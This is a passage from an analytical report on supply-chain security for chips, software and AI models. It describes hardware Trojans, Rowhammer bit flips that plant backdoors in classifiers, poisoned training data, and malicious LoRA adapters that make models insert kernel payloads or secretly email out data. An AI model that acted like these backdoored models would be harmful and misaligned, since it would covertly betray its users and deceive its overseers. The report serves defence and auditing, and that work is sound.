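However, some pairs of cells with different functions had identical via patterns. The 28-nanometre library had five such pairs, the 90- and 40-nanometre libraries had one each, and the 65-nanometre library had none. Most were opposites, such as a buffer, which passes its input on, and an inverter, which reverses it. Sharper pictures of the same kind would not separate them. The 2023 changes were at random positions, so the result of 37 out of 40 probably overstates how well the method would do against an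 attacker who picked look-alike cells.

To show what such an attacker could do, Dorschel and colleagues altered the layout of Ibex, another open-source processor. Two swaps in a 28-nanometre layout, or three in a 65-nanometre one, were enough to make the processor treat every program as fully privileged. They did not manufacture the altered chips. The Trojan has no trigger, so any test that tried a forbidden operation would expose it. Adding a hidden trigger would take considerably more swaps.

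Designers can counter this by telling their software not to use the look-alike cells. An attacker could still insert one, but it would look different from the cell it replaced. At 28 nanometres, banning the nine cell types involved increased the chip's area by only 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. The ban has to be in place before manufacture, so it doesn't help anyone who already owns the chips.

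### Supermicro and the H20

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had hidden chips the size of a grain of rice on server circuit boards made for Supermicro, an American company. Relying largely on anonymous sources, the magazine's reporters wrote that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the report in detail, and the US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt the denials. An outside firm hired by Supermicro examined a sample of boards and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer follow-up in 2021.

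Neither article came with an altered board or a technical analysis that others could check. Their absence counts against the story more than it would against a claim about doping, because an extra component on a circuit board is visible from outside or in an X-ray, and an inspector can compare the board with its design without destroying it. If altered boards had reached so many companies, somebody should have been able to produce one.

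In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US limits on exports to China. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for location tracking in exported chips. It also said that American experts, whom it did not name, considered Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology mature. It published no technical evidence. Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely, and argued a few days later that building one in would help hackers.

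A proposal to require tracking in future chips is weak evidence of a secret feature in existing ones. Nvidia's denial doesn't settle the question either, and outsiders would find it hard to verify. The imaging method requires the chip's layout file, which chip companies guard closely. The largest chip in Puschner's experiment also had only 1.5 million cells, while a modern AI chip has tens of billions of transistors.

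### Hardware that changes a model as it runs

A Trojan in an AI chip could also plant a backdoor in a model. In *Evil from Within* (2023), Warnecke and colleagues put such a Trojan into a commercial accelerator, a chip that speeds up neural network calculations. The Trojan does nothing until the chip is in use and the attacker programs it with replacements for certain weights in a chosen model. When the accelerator runs that model, the Trojan uses the replacements instead of the real values.

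An accelerator has little spare memory, so the researchers looked for a backdoor that changes as few weights as possible. They demonstrated it on a system that recognises traffic signs, the same task Gu and colleagues had used. Because the attacker programs the Trojan after the chip is made, nobody at the factory has to know which model the customer will run.

An attacker may be able to change a weight without a Trojan by exploiting a weakness in unaltered memory chips. Memory stores bits as tiny charges in closely packed rows. Reading one row many times rapidly can flip bits in neighbouring rows from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, an effect called Rowhammer. In 2025 Xiang Li and colleagues at George Mason University showed that flipping one bit can be enough to create a backdoor in an image classifier.

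Changing one bit can greatly change a weight because of the way computers store numbers. A typical format stores each weight as a number between 1 and 2 multiplied by a power of two, with the exponent in a separate group of bits. For example, the weight 0.1 is 1.6 × 2⁻⁴. Flipping one bit of the exponent can change it from −4 to 0, which makes the weight 1.6, sixteen times larger.

Suppose this weight connects a neuron in the second-to-last layer to the label "speed limit". If the neuron's output is 0.05 on a normal picture, the flip raises that label's score by 0.05 × 1.5 = 0.075, which rarely changes the answer. The attacker designs a trigger pattern that raises the neuron's output to, say, 10. The flip then adds 15 to the score, and the network answers "speed limit". Li's team reported that, on average over several datasets and types of network, the attack succeeded 99.6% of the time and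 lowered accuracy on normal pictures by only 0.06%.

The attacker has to know the model's weights and run a program on the same machine, which is most plausible on shared servers. Error-correcting memory can repair a single flipped bit but may not stop an attacker who flips several at once. In another 2025 experiment, researchers at the University of Toronto caused such flips in the memory of an Nvidia graphics processor, and a single flip ruined a model's accuracy. Nvidia advised customers to turn on error correction.

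Inspecting the stored model would reveal neither attack, because neither changes the file on disk. The file's cryptographic hash would still match the developer's, and a scanner that reads the weights, such as Microsoft's, would examine a clean model. Retraining the model wouldn't remove the Trojan from the accelerator.

Checking the weights in memory while the model runs would reveal a flipped bit if the check came after the flip, but it could miss the accelerator Trojan, which substitutes its weights inside the chip. A defender could run the same inputs on hardware from another manufacturer and compare the answers, much as diverse double-compiling compares two compilers, but this would help only if the inputs included the trigger.

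## Verifying how software, chips and models were made

A buyer who can't find a backdoor by inspecting a product can instead ask for evidence of how it was made. If the materials were sound and every step did what it should, the product should be sound too, even if it is hard to inspect. This approach works best for software, because other people can cheaply repeat the production process.

### Compiling the same source twice

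In a reproducible build, independent parties compile the same source code and compare the results bit for bit. If an attacker controls a company's build machine, as at SolarWinds, the company's executable will differ from everyone else's, and the mismatch is reason to investigate even if nobody understands it yet.

Most software needs some work before this is possible. Build tools often record the time, a folder name or the order in which the computer listed the files, so two untampered builds of the same source can differ. Developers remove these variations one at a time, for instance by making every tool use the date of the last source change. They also publish the exact versions of the compiler and libraries so that others can set up the same environment.

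Adoption is fairly high in some Linux distributions. Debian's tests reproduce more than 90% of its packages, and in 2025 Fedora's developers put their figure at about 90% and proposed raising it to 99%. Julien Malka and colleagues rebuilt more than 700,000 packages from old versions of Nixpkgs, another large collection, and reproduced between 69% and 91% of them, with higher rates for newer versions. These figures measure how many packages somebody could verify, but most computers still install a package without checking whether anyone has reproduced it.

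Everyone in the comparison starts from the same source. XZ's release archive differed from its repository, and builders who all used the archive would have produced the same backdoored library. If they shared a backdoored compiler, they would also all inherit its backdoor, which is the problem diverse double-compiling addresses.

### Signatures and build records

Unlike a signature on the finished file, a signed build record states which version of the source the build service used and which steps it ran. About one in six files uploaded in 2025 to PyPI, the main library of Python packages, came with a signed record of its origin.

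| Check | What a pass shows | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The key's holder approved this file | An update altered before signing, as at SolarWinds |
| Signed build record | The build service reports using this source | An update from a compromised build service |
| Independent rebuild | This source produces this executable | Malicious code in the source, or in a shared compiler |

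Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, reports that in late 2026 two releases of a Microsoft package on PyPI stole access keys for Microsoft's cloud and for GitHub as soon as Python started. A user who had checked that the package came from its usual page would still have installed the malware.

The other incident involved a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports that the copy was available for about 11 hours on 29 October in the marketplace run by Cursor, an AI code editor. An Anthropic employee said the versions on the company's official channels were unaffected. Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) analyses the payload, which gave the attacker lasting remote access. A signature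 from Anthropic would have helped here, provided that the editor refused to install copies without one.

Software does not always make such checks, even when it has the information. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a flaw that researchers disclosed in September in four coding agents, from Anthropic, OpenAI, GitHub and Google. Marketplaces tied each plugin to the hash of a reviewed version. The agents requested that version but never checked that the files they received matched it, so an attacker could substitute other code.

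### Why a buyer cannot rebuild a chip

Rebuilding a chip would require a second factory and the confidential design files. Even then, the two chips could not be compared bit for bit like software files, because untampered chips of the same design always differ slightly and imaging their circuits destroys them.

Split manufacturing limits what an untrusted factory can learn about a chip's design. That factory makes the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring, which require the most advanced equipment. A factory the buyer trusts then adds the upper layers, whose thicker wires can be made with older equipment. An attacker in the untrusted factory sees millions of gates but not all the connections between them, so the attacker has to guess which gate controls, for example, the privilege bit that the A2 Trojan changed.

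However, an attacker can infer many of the hidden connections from the gates' positions, because design software puts connected gates close together to keep the wires short. In 2013 Jeyavijayan Rajendran and colleagues used this to recover 96% of the hidden connections, on average, in a set of small test circuits. A designer can scatter the gates to mislead an attacker, but this lengthens the wires and makes the chip slower. Moving partly finished wafers between two factories also adds cost and can ruin some of them. And if the Trojan was already in the design, the factories will build it into the chip.

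A buyer can sometimes use a reprogrammable chip and load the circuit after delivery, so the factory can't know which part of the chip will do what. Such chips are slower and use more power than purpose-built ones, so they suit a device that stores secret keys better than one that trains a large model.

### What comes with a downloaded model

Anyone can upload a model to a public library such as Hugging Face. A user who downloads one typically gets a file of weights, a description and an account name. The name is weaker evidence of who made the model than it looks. Hive Security explains that when somebody deletes an account, another person can register the same name and upload poisoned versions of models that people already trust.

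A hash or signature on the weights deals with that problem. The Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models in April 2025. Safer file formats also help, because some older formats let a model file run code on the user's computer as it loads. But neither measure shows what the publisher trained the model to do.

Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the code-security company Semgrep, tested how easily someone could alter an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. She posted her results on X in July 2026. She first trained the model to write code in a different style, and it kept to that style even when told to go back. She then used ten training examples to make it write code with a flaw that could let an attacker run commands remotely. The work took about an hour and cost less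 than $100. The model also produced the flaw in response to new kinds of request and in subject areas that the examples had not covered. Larger models were easier to alter. Antipov (2026), in *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?*, gives a fuller account of the test than most of the press.

Ten examples is far fewer than in the *SilentCall* experiment, where a backdoor triggered by a date never became reliable with fewer than 750. Paxton-Fear's model probably needed fewer because it wrote flawed code regularly, so it didn't have to learn when to leave the flaw out. A regular flaw is also easier to catch, since a user who ran an ordinary security scanner on the model's code might notice the pattern. Antipov doesn't name the model or give the share of answers that contained the flaw, so the result is better evidence of the attack's cost than of how well it works.

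AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes five open-weight models that behaved normally until a user asked for a change to a file in the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, and then inserted a malicious payload every time. Each model had been altered with a single LoRA adapter, a small file that users can add to a model. Origin, a security company, calls adapters "a lovely delivery mechanism", and its head of AI security, David Kaplan, built a model that secretly emailed out data when it worked on drug development. Public libraries hold hundreds of thousands of adapters, and an unaltered, properly signed base model does not protect a user who adds a malicious one.

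*Trained to betray*, by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft (November 2026), extended the problem to the post-training of coding agents. It described how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a partly or fully trained model) can lead an agent to run an attacker's code. The two require different records. A company that fine-tunes on a downloaded dataset can keep the dataset, hash it and search it later. If it starts from somebody else's checkpoint, the poison may be in data it has never seen, and even perfect records of its own work won't cover the checkpoint's earlier training.

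It is not clear whether anyone has deliberately poisoned a popular model. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) states that there is no public evidence of this for any widely used open-source model. Banerjee and Aarne cite an apparent counterexample, in which a researcher known as "Pliny the Liberator" put text in public code repositories in 2025. They say that DeepSeek R1 learned from this text how to get around its own safety training. The case is plausible, but it is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments because they rely on an account that Pliny co-wrote and describe no test that compares the model with one trained without the text.

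Semgrep concludes that outside auditors need access to a model's data, filters and training stages, because nobody can work out a model's behaviour from its weights. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* objects that reverse engineering is the wrong comparison, since the issue is whether someone has tampered with the model. It asks for a verified history and repeatable training. Despite the title, both want a record that someone other than the developer can check.

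### Proving which data produced the weights

A model developer could provide the equivalent of a reproducible build by hashing the dataset and recording the code, settings, random numbers and order of the training examples. An auditor would then repeat the training and compare the resulting weights with the developer's. The most obvious obstacle is that a full repeat takes as much computation as the original run.

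A repeated training run may also fail to match the original. Graphics processors split a large sum among thousands of small units and add up the partial results in an order that differs between processors. Because of rounding, the order affects the last digits. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) notes that two models trained on different types of processor can end up with different weights even when the data order and the random seed are the same. The differences start out tiny but can grow, because each training step builds on the one before. If a gap grew by 0.1% per step, it would be about 22,000 times larger after 10,000 steps.

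An auditor could accept weights that are close but not identical. Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed such a scheme in 2021, but other researchers soon found ways to fool it. Accepting small mismatches is risky in any case, because the attack on compilers by Chen and colleagues depended on differences of less than a millionth.

The 2024 proposal removes the differences instead. The trainer calculates with more digits than the final weights need and rounds after each stage, which eliminates most of the discrepancies. If one processor gets 0.12341999 and another gets 0.12342001, both round to 0.1234. Results near a rounding boundary can still differ, since 0.12344999 becomes 0.1234 but 0.12345001 becomes 0.1235. For these, the trainer records whether it rounded up or down, and the auditor rounds the same way. This method produced identical weights on three types of Nvidia processor, for an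 image model with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million. Leading models are thousands of times larger and train on thousands of processors at once, some of which fail during training.

An auditor can save computation by repeating only parts of the run. The developer saves the model at intervals and publishes a hash of each saved copy. The auditor then picks some intervals at random, retrains from one copy to the next and checks that the hashes match. This is a good way to check that the run as a whole took place as described, but it can easily miss a small secret addition. If the developer trained on unrecorded poison in only one of 500 intervals, an auditor who repeated 25 of them would have a 5% chance of picking that one, and would have to repeat 475 for a 95% chance. Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor could take hold after about four batches of poisoned text,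 so an attacker might well need only one interval.

Storage is another expense. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that a complete history might include the weights, the gradients (the slopes that tell the algorithm how to change them), the optimiser's working numbers and the data for every step, and acknowledge that this would probably be too much to store. For a model the size of LLaMA 2, with 70 billion weights, a common setup takes about 16 bytes per weight, or

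70,000,000,000 × 16 bytes ≈ 1.1 terabytes per step

The run had about 500,000 steps, so saving all of them would take roughly 560,000 terabytes. Saving one step in 1,000 would take an affordable 560 terabytes, but the auditor would have to recompute the steps in between.

Cryptography can make repeating the training unnecessary. In a zero-knowledge proof of training, the developer produces a short proof that the weights came from training on a dataset with a given hash, and anyone can check it without seeing the data. Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues built such a system in 2024. Checking the proof took 130 milliseconds, but producing it took about 15 minutes per training step for an image model with 10 million weights. At that rate, producing the proof for a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years, and the model is thousands of times smaller than a modern chatbot.

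If an auditor repeated the training exactly but reused the developer's tampered random numbers, they would reproduce the random features backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues. To prevent this, the buyer has to help choose the random seed, or both sides have to take it from a public source that neither controls.

### Official guidance and the proposals in *AI Integrity*

Governments have mostly focused on data records, which are much cheaper than proofs of training. In May 2025 the US agencies CISA, NSA and FBI, with partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advised organisations to keep a signed record of where their data came from and how it changed, and to check hashes when they download it. The guidance covers the expired-domain and Wikipedia attacks that Carlini and colleagues described. Since August 2025 the European Union has also required developers of new general-purpose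 models to publish a summary of their training data, including the largest 10% of the web domains they collected text from. These summaries are useful to copyright holders, but a list of domains is unlikely to reveal 250 poisoned pages.

Banerjee and Aarne go further in *AI Integrity*, which is about backdoors and secret loyalties in the most advanced models. They want developers to sign every checkpoint, check regularly that the model in use matches the approved one, and require more than one person to authorise a release or a change to the data. They also want developers to store datasets so that nobody can rewrite them unnoticed, sometimes plant known bad samples to see whether the filters still catch them, and record which model wrote any model-generated text.

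Their report also makes four recommendations to the US government:

- Pay expert teams to attack AI companies' systems and try to poison test models. One or two companies would volunteer at first, and by the third year the exercises could become mandatory for developers with large federal contracts.
- Have NIST write voluntary security standards at three levels. The lowest would protect against groups of about ten professionals with up to $1 million, and the highest against a state that can spend close to $1 billion and employ 1,000 people for years.
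- Set up a centre where developers and security agencies can share information about attacks, with legal protection for companies that report poisoning.
- Fund research programmes on detecting altered models, securing the computers that train them, and limiting the damage a compromised model can do.

The last of these concedes that records will not be enough. Banerjee and Aarne consider all their proposed defences underdeveloped, and they point out that an auditor who can't reproduce a training run will struggle to rule out tampering. They also suggest that agencies buy models from several developers and use the models to check one another, which resembles Wheeler's use of a second compiler. This check would help less if the developers had all trained on the same poisoned pages.

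### When the records are accurate and the model is still poisoned

A developer can record every step correctly and still train a poisoned model. 凤凰网 reported that the poisoned documents in the study by Hu and colleagues included fake commit messages, the notes that programmers attach to code changes. A record would correctly show that such a page came from a public repository on a certain date, and its hash would match. Banerjee and Aarne estimate that even if a filter removed 99.9% of the poison, an attacker would need to supply only about 0.0003% of a 100-trillion-token training set.

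An authorised insider is even harder to stop, because the records will show an approved person making an approved change. Requiring a second person's approval helps against a junior engineer. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about senior executives, who can often override security controls and give a business reason for unusual access. Records can deter these executives only if someone outside their control keeps a copy.

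Even a complete record of how a model was made would not settle whether its developer's intentions were acceptable. Semgrep observes that developers already train models to refuse some requests and avoid some subjects, and that one user may see this as poisoning while another sees it as alignment. If the record showed that a company had trained its model to avoid a topic, people could still disagree about whether it should have.

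The best reply to all this is that records are useful once somebody has noticed a problem. A developer whose model misbehaves can look up who added which data and when, and which other models used it, instead of having to suspect every document and every employee. Banerjee and Aarne think poisoned data is easier to find when the developer already knows what behaviour to look for.

Records of which model wrote each answer can help even when nobody can recognise the poison, as with the answers that filters failed to catch in the Phantom Transfer experiments. A developer that comes to distrust one model can then delete everything that model wrote without having to identify the poisoned answers. This also deletes a lot of good data, and the method fails if the attacker has spread the poison over many sources.

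After deleting poisoned data, the developer also has to retrain the model. How much work that takes depends on when the poison went in. If an insider added it during fine-tuning, the developer can go back to the last checkpoint before that and repeat a fairly cheap stage. But if 250 poisoned web pages were scattered at random through pretraining, the first of them would turn up, on average, after

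1 / 251 ≈ 0.4%

of the run. The last clean checkpoint would then be almost worthless, and the developer would have to repeat nearly all of the pretraining, which Banerjee and Aarne call financially catastrophic.
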